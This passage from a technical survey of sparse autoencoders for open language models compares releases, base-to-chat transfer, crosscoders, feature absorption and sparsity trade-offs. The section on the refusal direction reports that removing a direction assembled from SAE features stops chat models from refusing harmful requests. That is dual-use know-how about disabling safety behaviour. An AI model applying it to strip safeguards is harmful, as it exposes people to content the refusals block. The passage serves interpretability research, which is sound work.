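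Goodfire removed some features before release. About 30% of the 8B SAE's features are missing, along with 3.5% of the 70B SAE's. These figures include dead features, so they don't show how many Goodfire removed for being harmful. Most of the harmful ones related to graphic descriptions of criminal content, which also appear in the chat data. Anyone using these SAEs to look for toxic behavior may fail to find a matching feature only because Goodfire removed it. Goodfire has offered the unfiltered versions to safety researchers on request.

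Goodfire's sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct are released under Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 community licenses. The download pages, *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19* and *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, refer users to Goodfire's API for the features' labels, but Goodfire had deprecated both the API and the online demo by February 2026.

In November 2025, Neuronpedia added the SAE for the 70B model as `50-resid-post-gf`, with its own explanations, and soon added steering. The top-activating examples come from 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 1.3 million tokens in total, which is even less text than for the Gemma 4 SAEs. The 8B SAE is not in Neuronpedia's October 2026 list of releases, so anyone who downloads it will probably have to work out what its features mean.

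### Other autoencoders for Llama

Andy Arditi, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, trained SAEs on the residual stream of the Llama 3.1 8B chat model at layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 and 27. He made them for a study of "misaligned persona" features, but they can serve other purposes. They use BatchTopK and have 131,072 features. He trained them on activations from 500 million tokens, about 70% from general text and 30% from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with another 0.5% from examples of insecure code and bad medical advice.

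Arditi released versions of each SAE with different sparsity levels and used k = 64 in his own analysis. Neuronpedia's *llama3.1-8b-it · 7-resid-post-aa* page gives the path of the hosted version as `resid_post_layer_7/trainer_1`, where `trainer_1` identifies the version. The page also lists the architecture as "standard", so a reader could mistake the SAE for an older ReLU SAE.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published two sets of SAEs for the Llama 3.1 8B base model in 2024, both under an MIT license. *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* covers the MLPs at layers 23 and 29. *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* doubles the width, to 262,144 features if its name follows the usual convention, and adds the residual stream at the same two layers. Each SAE in the wider set was trained on about 8.5 billion tokens, 17 times as many as Arditi's.

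The wider set also uses a loss called MultiTopK. Ordinary TopK training tunes an SAE for a single value of k. MultiTopK sums the reconstruction error at more than one value of k, so users can choose the sparsity when they run the SAE. They can then compare sparsity levels using the same features, which they can't do with separate SAEs with different L0 values.

Smaller Llama models also have several SAEs. *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)* covers all 16 layers of the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 features and k = 32. The set takes up about 8 GiB. dlouapre's *Sparse Auto-Encoders (SAEs) for Mechanistic Interpretability* lists EleutherAI's SAEs and skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B, and a cross-layer transcoder with 524k features. qresearch's *SAEs* includes single-layer SAEs for the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B and for two Llama models that DeepSeek trained to reason.

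No SAE for Llama 4 appears to be public. In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed neither a Llama 4 model nor a release for one.

### Qwen-Scope and other model families

Alibaba's Qwen team has published a much larger suite for its own models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models. It has 544 SAEs in 14 groups, each with one SAE per layer. Six of the models are base models, and the seventh is the chat version of Qwen3.5 27B.

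All the SAEs use TopK, with k set to 50 or 100. The Qwen team trained them on text from Qwen's own pretraining data. Unlike He and colleagues, the team kept the extra loss term for dead features, and almost all the SAEs had a negligible number of dead features. The team also discarded activations of extreme length, which occurred most often at the first token of a text in the two smaller Qwen3 models. These SAEs may therefore work poorly on first tokens.

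Five of the models are dense, meaning every token passes through all of a layer's weights. The SAEs for each dense model have a single width, with one group at k = 50 and another at k = 100, so a user can see the effect of sparsity alone. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP weights. For these, Qwen released one group of SAEs with 32k features and k = 50 and another with 128k features and k = 100, so any difference between the groups could come from the width, the sparsity or both.

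A name such as `SAE-Res-Qwen3.5-27B-W80K-L0_100` gives the site, model, width and k. The exact width is 81,920, according to Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b*. The paper numbers layers from 1, but the files start at `layer0`, so it is easy to load the wrong layer. Neuronpedia hosts only one layer for each of three Qwen-Scope models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists these as layer 11 for the 2B model, 15 for the 9B and 31 for the 27B.

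Qwen-Scope has its own license and unusual conditions. Qwen prohibits using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities except for scientific research, and violators automatically lose their authorization. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the paper, which presents the SAEs as practical tools for steering models, sorting data and improving training. A company that wants to use them in a product should probably ask Qwen first.

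Independent researchers have added single-layer SAEs for other Qwen models. Adam Karvonen trained BatchTopK SAEs for four Qwen 3 models, and David Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs for the 0.8B and 4B versions of Qwen 3.5. The names of these six models lack the "Base" that Qwen adds to the names of its base models, so the SAEs are apparently for the chat versions. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer model. Its developer trained each SAE on 110 million tokens of code, to select features for a system that speeds up text generation. The release also includes earlier checkpoints, which reconstruct the model's reasoning text better. These SAEs are probably a poor choice for studying ordinary conversation.

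Arditi released BatchTopK SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in September 2025. Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* page lists them with 131k features and hosts them for layers including 3, 7, 11, 15 and 23. Goodfire has published an SAE for layer 15 of the same model and one for layer 37 of DeepSeek-R1.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has one SAE for each of two base models. Chanin's is for layer 16 of the 7B model, and Bartosz Cywiński's is for layer 32 of the 32B. *olmo 3 7b think saes* has SAEs for four layers of the 7B reasoning model, but each was trained on only about 20 million tokens, while the smallest SAEs in the first Gemma Scope were trained on 200 times as many.

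### The main releases compared

The table includes only Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4 and leaves out some smaller releases for other models. "Residual" means the residual stream, and a dash means the detail is unclear. For Karvonen's, Chanin's and Cywiński's SAEs, the date is when Neuronpedia announced them.

| Model | Developer of the SAEs | Layers | Sites | Width | L0 | Activation function | License | Date |
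|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, base | Google DeepMind | all | residual, attention, MLP; transcoders for 2B | 16k to 1M | varies | JumpReLU | CC-BY-4.0 | July 2024 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | Google DeepMind | 10, 22, 34 | residual | 131k | varies | JumpReLU | CC-BY-4.0 | July 2024 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | Google DeepMind | 9, 20, 31 | residual | 16k, 131k | varies | JumpReLU | CC-BY-4.0 | July 2024 |
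| Gemma 3, five sizes, base and chat | Google DeepMind | all | residual, attention, MLP, transcoders | 16k to 1M | 10 to 150 | JumpReLU | CC-BY-4.0 | December 2025 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 31B, apparently base | Chanin | 17; 21; 30 | residual | 65k; 65k; 131k | – | – | – | June 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | He and colleagues | all | residual, attention, MLP, transcoders | 32k, 128k | 50 | TopK, then JumpReLU | Apache 2.0 | October 2024 |
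| Llama 3.1 8B, base | EleutherAI | 23, 29 | residual, MLP | 131k, 262k | adjustable at 262k | TopK | MIT | 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Goodfire | 19 | residual | – | 91 | ReLU | Llama 3.1 | January 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Arditi | 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, 27 | residual | 131k | 64 and others | BatchTopK | – | May 2025 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | independent | all | – | 32k | 32 | TopK | Llama 3.2 | – |
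| Llama 3.3 70B, chat | Goodfire | 50 | residual | 65k | 121 | ReLU | Llama 3.3 | January 2025 |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, Qwen3.5 2B and 9B, base | Qwen | all | residual | 32k or 64k | 50, 100 | TopK | Qwen | May 2026 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, base | Qwen | all | residual | 32k; 128k | 50; 100 | TopK | Qwen | May 2026 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, chat | Qwen | all | residual | 80k | 50, 100 | TopK | Qwen | May 2026 |
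| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 14B and 32B, apparently chat | Karvonen | 14; 18; 20; 32 | residual | 65k | 80, except 32B (–) | BatchTopK | – | May 2026 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 4B, apparently chat | Chanin | 11; 15 | residual | 65k | – | – | – | June 2026 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, apparently chat | independent | all | – | 40k | 50 | TopK | – | – |
| gpt-oss-20b, chat | Arditi | at least 3, 7, 11, 15, 23 | residual | 131k | – | BatchTopK | – | September 2025 |
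| Olmo 3 7B, base | Chanin | 16 | residual | 65k | – | – | – | June 2026 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | Cywiński | 32 | residual | 131k | – | BatchTopK | – | May 2026 |

SAEs at every layer are common for base models and rare for chat models outside Gemma 3. In the table, 14 base models and eight chat models have them, and five of those chat models are Gemma 3 models. Of the other three, only Qwen3.5 27B has a full suite from its own developer. The sets for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3.8 27B are independent uploads.

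Few of these releases include transcoders. Only Gemma Scope (for the 2B model), Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope have them at every layer. Developers have published transcoders separately for other models, such as EleutherAI's for Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen-Scope has none, which makes it less suitable for circuit tracing.

For the Llama 3.1 8B base model, Llama Scope is the obvious starting point. For the 8B chat model, Arditi's SAEs are probably the better choice for most purposes, because they cover seven layers, were trained on both general text and chats, and have explanations on Neuronpedia. Goodfire's SAE may still suit someone who wants features learned entirely from conversations. Few SAEs exist for Llama 3.3 70B, and Goodfire's SAE at layer 50 may miss concepts that the model represents mainly in early layers.

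## Do autoencoders trained on a base model work on its chat version?

Autoencoders trained on a base model can usually reconstruct the chat version's activations. They are less reliable for studying behavior that chat training adds, such as refusing harmful requests. This matters because most public suites are for base models, while most safety questions are about chat models.

### Tests of reconstruction

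The first tests, in 2024, used Mistral 7B. Researchers trained one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, using the same middle layer and the same web text, then ran both on the chat model. The chat model's loss rose by 0.08 with the chat SAE spliced in and by 0.10 with the base SAE. The base SAE had more active features per token (126 compared with 101) and explained less of the variance (61% compared with 69%). The chat SAE transferred less well to the base model, where it raised the loss by 0.28, more than twice as much as the base model's own SAE.

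Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the Gemma 2 9B chat model, using 1,024 replies that the model wrote to prompts from Google's own instruction data. The base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the chat SAEs, but the gap in FVU was larger. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly existing features are active, and adds some new features that have little effect on next-token predictions. An SAE could miss those new features without raising the loss much. If this is right, a small rise in loss is weak evidence that a base SAE contains the features a safety researcher needs.

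Lieberum and colleagues trained the chat SAEs in this comparison on the same kind of pretraining documents as the base SAEs, but put the markers for a user's message and a model's reply around each document. Neither set of SAEs was trained on real conversations, so the comparison can't show what training an SAE on conversations would have produced.

For Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues tested all 64 of their residual-stream SAEs on the chat model, using about 4,000 chat histories from WildChat, a public collection. The increase in loss and the L0 were not significantly higher than on the base model, except at layer 31, the last one. The L15R-32x SAE raised the chat model's loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model. They think this is because predictions in chat tasks are less sensitive to errors in the activations, and they don't conclude that the SAE suits the chat model better.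 They had no SAE trained on the chat model to compare with, so the test doesn't show how much better a dedicated one would be.

The most systematic test covers six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the base models with web text, then changed one thing at a time. Switching the text to LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations raised FVU by about 5%. Switching the model to its chat version added another 2% to 3%. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models with chat text. That gap may be an underestimate, because the chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data.

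The Qwen2.5 SAEs barely got worse in any of these tests. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. The same may be true of newer Qwen models, which would help users of Qwen-Scope, since it covers mostly base models.

### Where transfer fails, and a cheap repair

The Mistral figures above exclude tokens with unusually large activations, which make up fewer than 1% of tokens and are mostly the start-of-text marker and some line breaks. Including them lowered the base SAE's explained variance on the chat model from 61% to 32%. Anyone using a base SAE on a chat model should probably ignore its output on the first token.

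Transfer also failed on Google's original Gemma 2B, the generation before Gemma 2. Its base and chat weights differ unusually much. Comparing the two versions' activations on the same text is a quick way to spot such cases. For a version of Mistral 7B finetuned on mathematics, the average cosine similarity with the base model was 0.96, and the base SAE still worked reasonably well. For a version of the original Gemma 2B finetuned on code, the similarity was 0.67, and the SAE did much worse.

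When a base SAE transfers badly, a little more training may be enough to fix it. Researchers trained the Mistral base SAE further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. After this training, the base SAE's explained variance rose to 65% even with the outliers included, and its L0 fell to 86.

### Old features in new contexts

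Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a feature means the same thing in both models. Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat versions on the same text and selected the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two activations differed most. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the base SAE's features that were active in at least one version were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that the chat model uses directions that already existed in the base model, but in different contexts.

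The base SAE captured part of what had changed on these tokens. Its squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base activations. This error is still large and could include some of what chat training added.

Refusal is a useful test because earlier research had found a single direction that largely controls it. The direction is a chat model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones, and removing it stops the model from refusing. Galichin and colleagues looked for this direction in a base SAE for layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They chose the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the chat model, then did the same for the base model. Only five features were in both groups.

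They then combined each group's decoder directions to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible:

| Features chosen from | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the combined direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

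Before the intervention, nearly all the chat model's responses to harmful requests were safe. The base SAE therefore contained features that matter for refusal, but a researcher looking at the base model's activity would have chosen the wrong ones. For the same reason, an explanation based on text that activates a feature in the base model may be wrong or incomplete for the chat model.

The base SAE also did not describe refusal compactly, since even the better group of 64 features left 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. An SAE trained on conversations can need far fewer features. In an experiment on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, it took more than 32 features from an SAE trained on web text to approximate the refusal direction better than one feature from an SAE trained on the chat dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. The training text mattered more than the model, as an SAE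 trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text.

An SAE's training data is worth checking, as well as the model named in its title. The Gemma 2 9B chat SAEs weren't trained on real conversations, whereas Goodfire's SAEs for Llama were trained only on them, and Arditi's on a mix of real conversations and other data. The Llama SAEs may have more useful features for studying refusal.

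### Further training on the chat model's own replies

Gemma Scope 2 combines the two approaches. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, another public collection of conversations, and had the Gemma 3 chat models write the replies. They then trained each base SAE further on the chat model's activations for this text. The original replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many chatbots, so generating new ones gives activations closer to Gemma's in normal use.

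Starting from the base SAE made training faster and kept the sparsity more stable. It also lets researchers compare features one to one, because each chat SAE feature began as a particular base SAE feature. SAEs trained from scratch would be much harder to match up, because different random starting weights alone lead to different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of features were shared between SAEs trained with different starting weights on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. If someone trained the base and chat SAEs separately, most of the differences between them might have nothing to do with chat training.

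A feature can move during finetuning, so it is worth checking how similar its two decoder directions are before treating them as the same feature.

The method could also miss features that exist only in the chat model. The chat SAE has the same width as the base SAE, so a new feature can appear only if an old one changes its role. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier evidence that moving an SAE to a chat model doesn't usually require replacing many features. But that evidence came mainly from reconstruction metrics, which a few rare features would barely affect.

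### Which features are specific to the chat model?

A crosscoder can search for such features directly. In this version, it reads the activations of the base and chat models at the same layer and gives each feature a single value, f, but two decoder directions:

x̂_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

x̂_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to almost nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

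Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A value near 0.5 means that both models share the feature, and a value above 0.9 marks it as chat-only. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this test can be badly misleading. They trained crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B with a mix of web and chat text. One trained with an L1 penalty produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features, but most of them were also present in the base model.

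The L1 penalty causes two kinds of error. One is an extreme form of shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a value of 1, and its concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation but one of only 0.15 to the base model's. With λ = 0.4, the part of the loss that depends on the length b of the base direction is (0.15 − b)² + 0.4b, which is lowest at b = 0. The chat direction settles at a length of 0.8. Δ is then exactly 1, even though the concept exists in both models.

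The other error comes from splitting a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. The penalty for each feature is its value times the sum of its two lengths, so one shared feature with lengths of 1 and 1 gets the same total penalty as a chat-only and a base-only feature with a length of 1 each. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

BatchTopK largely fixed both problems, because it doesn't penalize the lengths and because splitting a concept uses two of the limited number of active features. Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed a further check that they were missing from the base model's activations. Many also had clear meanings. One is active when a user asks how to build a bomb but not when a user insults French people, and another does the reverse. Others respond to false statements by the user or to questions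 about the model's own feelings.

To see whether these features affect behavior, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. Near the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. Adding every feature closed 78% of the gap there, but only 59% over whole replies, where the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered slightly more than all its features together.

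These results may be compatible with feature drift. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different contexts. Some of their chat-only refusal features could therefore be drifted features of the kind Galichin and colleagues found in the same model.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) describe two simpler methods in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the chat model and then checked which of its features were missing from the base model. This worked well, but it is likely to overlook features that the base model already had and the chat model uses in new ways. They also trained an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, so that it had to describe only what had changed.

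More recent work extends crosscoders to other kinds of training. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses them to compare alignment methods, and sorts shared features by whether training preserved, strengthened, weakened or redirected them. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) studies tool use learned through reinforcement learning. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 can't be used this way because they compare layers of one model.

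### Special tokens and role markers

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. Much of the difference between it and the base model appears at these tokens. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on them. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the predictions came at least as close to the chat model's as they did when adding the more chat-specific half of the features.

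The model has read the whole request by the last marker before its reply, so its activation there can reflect whether the request is harmful. Galichin and colleagues measured the refusal direction at this position. Base SAEs are at a disadvantage here because pretraining documents rarely contain such markers. Lieberum and colleagues trained even the Gemma 2 9B chat SAEs without the markers that open the user's turn, because activations there are much larger than the rest and identical in every document. Feature values at those positions are probably meaningless.

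The markers also affect how people interpret features. A feature for harmful requests may never be strongly active on web pages, so top-activating examples from web text alone could suggest the wrong meaning. For Arditi's SAEs for gpt-oss-20b and the Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B chat models, Neuronpedia shows separate top examples from chat and non-chat text. It also lets users switch between a formatted conversation and the raw tokens. The raw view is more useful for these features because it shows exactly which marker each one is active on.

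## How do width and sparsity change what an autoencoder finds?

Width and L0 affect which features an SAE contains and how accurately it reconstructs activations. A wide SAE has more specific features than a narrow one, but it often splits a general concept across several of them. An SAE with a low L0 uses fewer features to describe each token, but its features are more likely to combine several concepts or to be unexpectedly inactive on some relevant examples.

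### The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction

At a fixed width, reconstruction improves as L0 rises. In the toy case from the first section, one token needed two features, and keeping only one left a large error. Real activations contain many more concepts, so the error falls gradually. Both Gemma Scope suites show this pattern.

Width also helps, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a close match for an activation. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs with similar L0 values but very different widths. The Gemma rows are from the first Gemma Scope. The last column uses the older scale, on which a score of zero corresponds to the loss from deleting the activation.

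| Model | Width | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| GPT-2 Small | 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 43 | 1.72 | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 42 | 1.59 | 98.5% |

The errors can be compared only within the same model. For GPT-2, making the SAE 128 times as wide cut the error by 58%, but the last doubling of its width cut it by only 6%. Doubling the width of the Gemma SAE cut its error by 8%.

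Both kinds of improvement have a cost. With a higher L0, there are more features to read for each token, and Lieberum and colleagues found that the influence on the model's prediction is also more diffuse. A wider SAE takes more memory. Each activation in the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 numbers, so the encoder and decoder together have:

- 2 × 2,560 × 16,384, or about 84 million weights, at a width of 16k
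- 2 × 2,560 × 262,144, or about 1.3 billion weights, at a width of 262k

The wider SAE covers one layer and has about a third as many weights as the language model. It takes up 5.4 GB in 32-bit precision. L0 doesn't affect either figure.

### How often a feature is active

If an SAE has M features and an average of L0 are active on each token, the mean firing rate is L0 / M. For an SAE with 262,144 features and an L0 of 100, that rate is about 0.04%. In a sample of 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens, an average feature would then be active on 1,800 tokens. At an L0 of 10, it would be active on 180.

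| Width | L0 of 10 | L0 of 50 | L0 of 100 | L0 of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 2,880 | 14,400 | 28,800 | 43,200 |
| 262k | 180 | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| 1M | 45 | 225 | 450 | 675 |

Actual firing rates are very uneven, and a few frequent features can raise the mean a lot. For example, 100 features that are each active on 10% of tokens add 10 to L0. In a 262k-wide SAE with an L0 of 50, they would account for a fifth of all activity but less than 0.04% of the features. Most other features would be active less often than the table suggests. Lieberum and colleagues found that firing rates mostly fell as width increased from 16k to 524k.

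In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) counted rare features in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, using 10 million tokens of web text. With an L0 of about 50, an average feature in a 131k-wide SAE would be active about 3,800 times, but about 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times, and half of those were never active. In the 16k-wide SAE, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times.

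Many of the features that were silent in this test activated on other text. The test used 256-token passages. When Paulo and colleagues used 1,024-token passages, the length used in the SAEs' training, the share of silent features fell from 15% to 5%. It fell to 1% with short passages from the Pile, which is closer to the training data. The researchers suggest that the wider SAE learned more features specific to its training data. Some Neuronpedia pages use even shorter passages of 128 tokens, so a feature with no examples there may need longer text.

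A rare feature also provides few examples on which to base an explanation. If it is active on several tokens in each passage, 180 activations may come from only a few dozen passages, and some of those may be near-copies.

### Splitting and combining features

In **feature splitting**, one feature in a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specific ones in a wider SAE. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's early work. A small SAE had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

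Wider SAEs also contain features with no counterpart in narrower ones. To find them, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the change in error. Adding a feature usually reduced the error if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. Otherwise, adding it usually increased the error, because the combined SAE then counted the same information twice.

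By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE were missing from an SAE half as wide. One of these activates on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE has a similarity of only about 0.3. Narrow SAEs therefore miss some concepts entirely, as well as describing others too broadly.

Wide SAEs can combine concepts that could be separate features. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. Six features, one for each color and shape, would be enough, but a blue square would activate two of them. An SAE with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature per object. Training for sparsity therefore favors the nine combinations, even though they contain no new information.

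Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second, much smaller SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE approximated each direction using about four of its 2,304 units. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns are incomplete.

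Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not find "canonical" features, meaning a unique and complete set that can't be broken down further. The narrow SAEs they studied were incomplete, and the wide ones contained combinations of features. They tested only two models, and they looked for combinations only in GPT-2.

Random starting weights make it harder to compare SAEs of different widths. Two SAEs of the same width may share only about 30% of their features, so some features that seem to appear only at a greater width may be due to a different random start. The extra training runs in Gemma Scope 2 provide a way to check this.

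### Feature absorption

**Feature absorption** happens when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which might be active on 95% of such words but not on an arbitrary 5%.

The gap appears because it makes the SAE sparser. Suppose the model's activation for the word "short" is s + w, where s stands for starting with S and w for the word itself. An SAE with separate features for s and w needs both to be active to reconstruct the activation. If the "short" feature's decoder direction instead points along s + w, that feature can reconstruct the activation alone. The S feature can then stay inactive on "short", which lowers L0 without adding error.

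This is hard to notice on a page of top-activating examples, because every example starts with S. The explanation would probably be "words starting with S", which fits the examples but wrongly implies that the feature also fires on the missing words. Anyone using the feature as a detector would miss those words without warning.

Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption with a linear classifier trained to recognize a word's first letter. The classifier gives a direction for each letter. They then compare how much the main features for that letter add along this direction (call it A_main) with how much other features add (A_other):

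absorption = A_other / (A_main + A_other)

If the S feature contributes 0.2 on "short" and the "short" feature contributes 0.6, the absorption score for that word is 75%. Partial absorption like this is common, and it often involves several absorbing features.

Absorption increases as SAEs get wider and decreases as L0 rises. A wider SAE has room for more features for individual words, and a higher L0 reduces the pressure to activate fewer features. Karvonen and colleagues found the effect of width both in their own SAEs and in Gemma Scope SAEs from 16k to 1M wide. They trained all of their own SAEs on 500 million tokens, so undertraining of the wider ones could explain that result. Undertraining is less likely to explain the Gemma Scope result, because Google DeepMind trained the 1M-wide SAEs on four times as many tokens as the 16k-wide ones.

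### How far does Matryoshka training help?

Matryoshka training is named after Russian nesting dolls. It requires the first part of an SAE's feature list to reconstruct the activation alone, then a longer part, and so on up to the full list. A 16,384-wide SAE might use the first 1,024 features, the first 4,096 and then all of them. If x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features, the loss is:

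L = ‖x − x̂_1024‖² + ‖x − x̂_4096‖² + ‖x − x̂_16384‖² + sparsity penalty

Suppose the S feature is among the first 1,024 and the "short" feature is not. If the S feature is inactive on "short", nothing else in the first group can make up for it, so the first error term rises and penalizes this absorption. General features also stay in the early part of the list, even if later features cover the same concept in more detail. Two features in the same group can still absorb each other, so the method doesn't remove the problem completely.

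McDougall and colleagues found that lower-numbered features in the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs are active much more often than higher-numbered ones, although the features aren't strictly ordered by frequency.

Karvonen and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other types, at widths from 4k to 65k and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of eight metrics in the usual L0 range of about 40 to 200, although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. This advantage often disappeared at L0 values above 200. Their absorption increased only slightly with width.

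Two of those five metrics have since turned out to be unreliable. Both involve removing the features for one concept and checking the effect on classifiers. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested them on artificial activations with known features. One metric, spurious correlation removal, scored a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The other, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had found the true features. With some settings, both scores fell as SAEs for Gemma 2 2B received more training.

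Matryoshka training does better on the other three of the five metrics. One measures absorption. Another tests whether a single feature can identify a labeled concept, such as the language of a text. The third, RAVEL, tests whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides further support, using the same kind of artificial data. Matryoshka SAEs matched the known features best, again despite poor reconstruction. But about two thirds of the features in this data belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Matryoshka training is designed for this structure, and it is unclear how much of a real model's activity has it. There is fairly strong evidence that the method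 reduces absorption, but weaker evidence that it makes SAEs more useful in general.

### Can L0 be too low or too high?

If a token involves 30 concepts and only 10 features can be active, the SAE has to leave some concepts out or combine them. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such combinations explain why SAEs with a higher L0 do better on RAVEL.

In Chanin's tests on artificial data, raising L0 past some point made features increasingly active in the wrong places on most types of SAE, though the decoder directions still matched the true features well. An explanation based on the text that activates such a feature could be misleading, even if its decoder direction is right.

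Nobody knows how many concepts are active on a token in a real language model, so nobody can calculate the correct L0. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise, because lower values often make features easier for people to interpret, while higher values improve reconstruction and reduce absorption. The "small" SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have a target L0 of 10, which is lower than any that Karvonen and colleagues targeted.

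### Rare features are slightly easier to interpret

McDougall and colleagues had a language model explain features of Gemma 3 1B, then tested whether the explanations could predict which passages activate each feature. The explanations scored slightly better for features that are active less often. This fits the results on width, because Karvonen and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues both found higher scores for wider SAEs, whose features are rarer on average. The effect is probably small, since McDougall and colleagues found that neither width nor L0 significantly affected the scores in the same model.

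A higher score may also be due more to the test than to the feature. If a feature is active only on one unusual phrase, that phrase is easy to tell apart from random text, whereas a frequent feature may have a broad meaning that is harder to put into words. Karvonen and colleagues also left out dead features and sampled only 2 million tokens, so their averages probably provide little information about the rarest features in the widest SAEs.

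### Choosing an autoencoder for a task

The best width depends mostly on how specific the concept is:

- **For a narrow topic**, such as one chemical element, a width of 262k or 1M is a better bet, because a 16k-wide SAE may have no feature for it.
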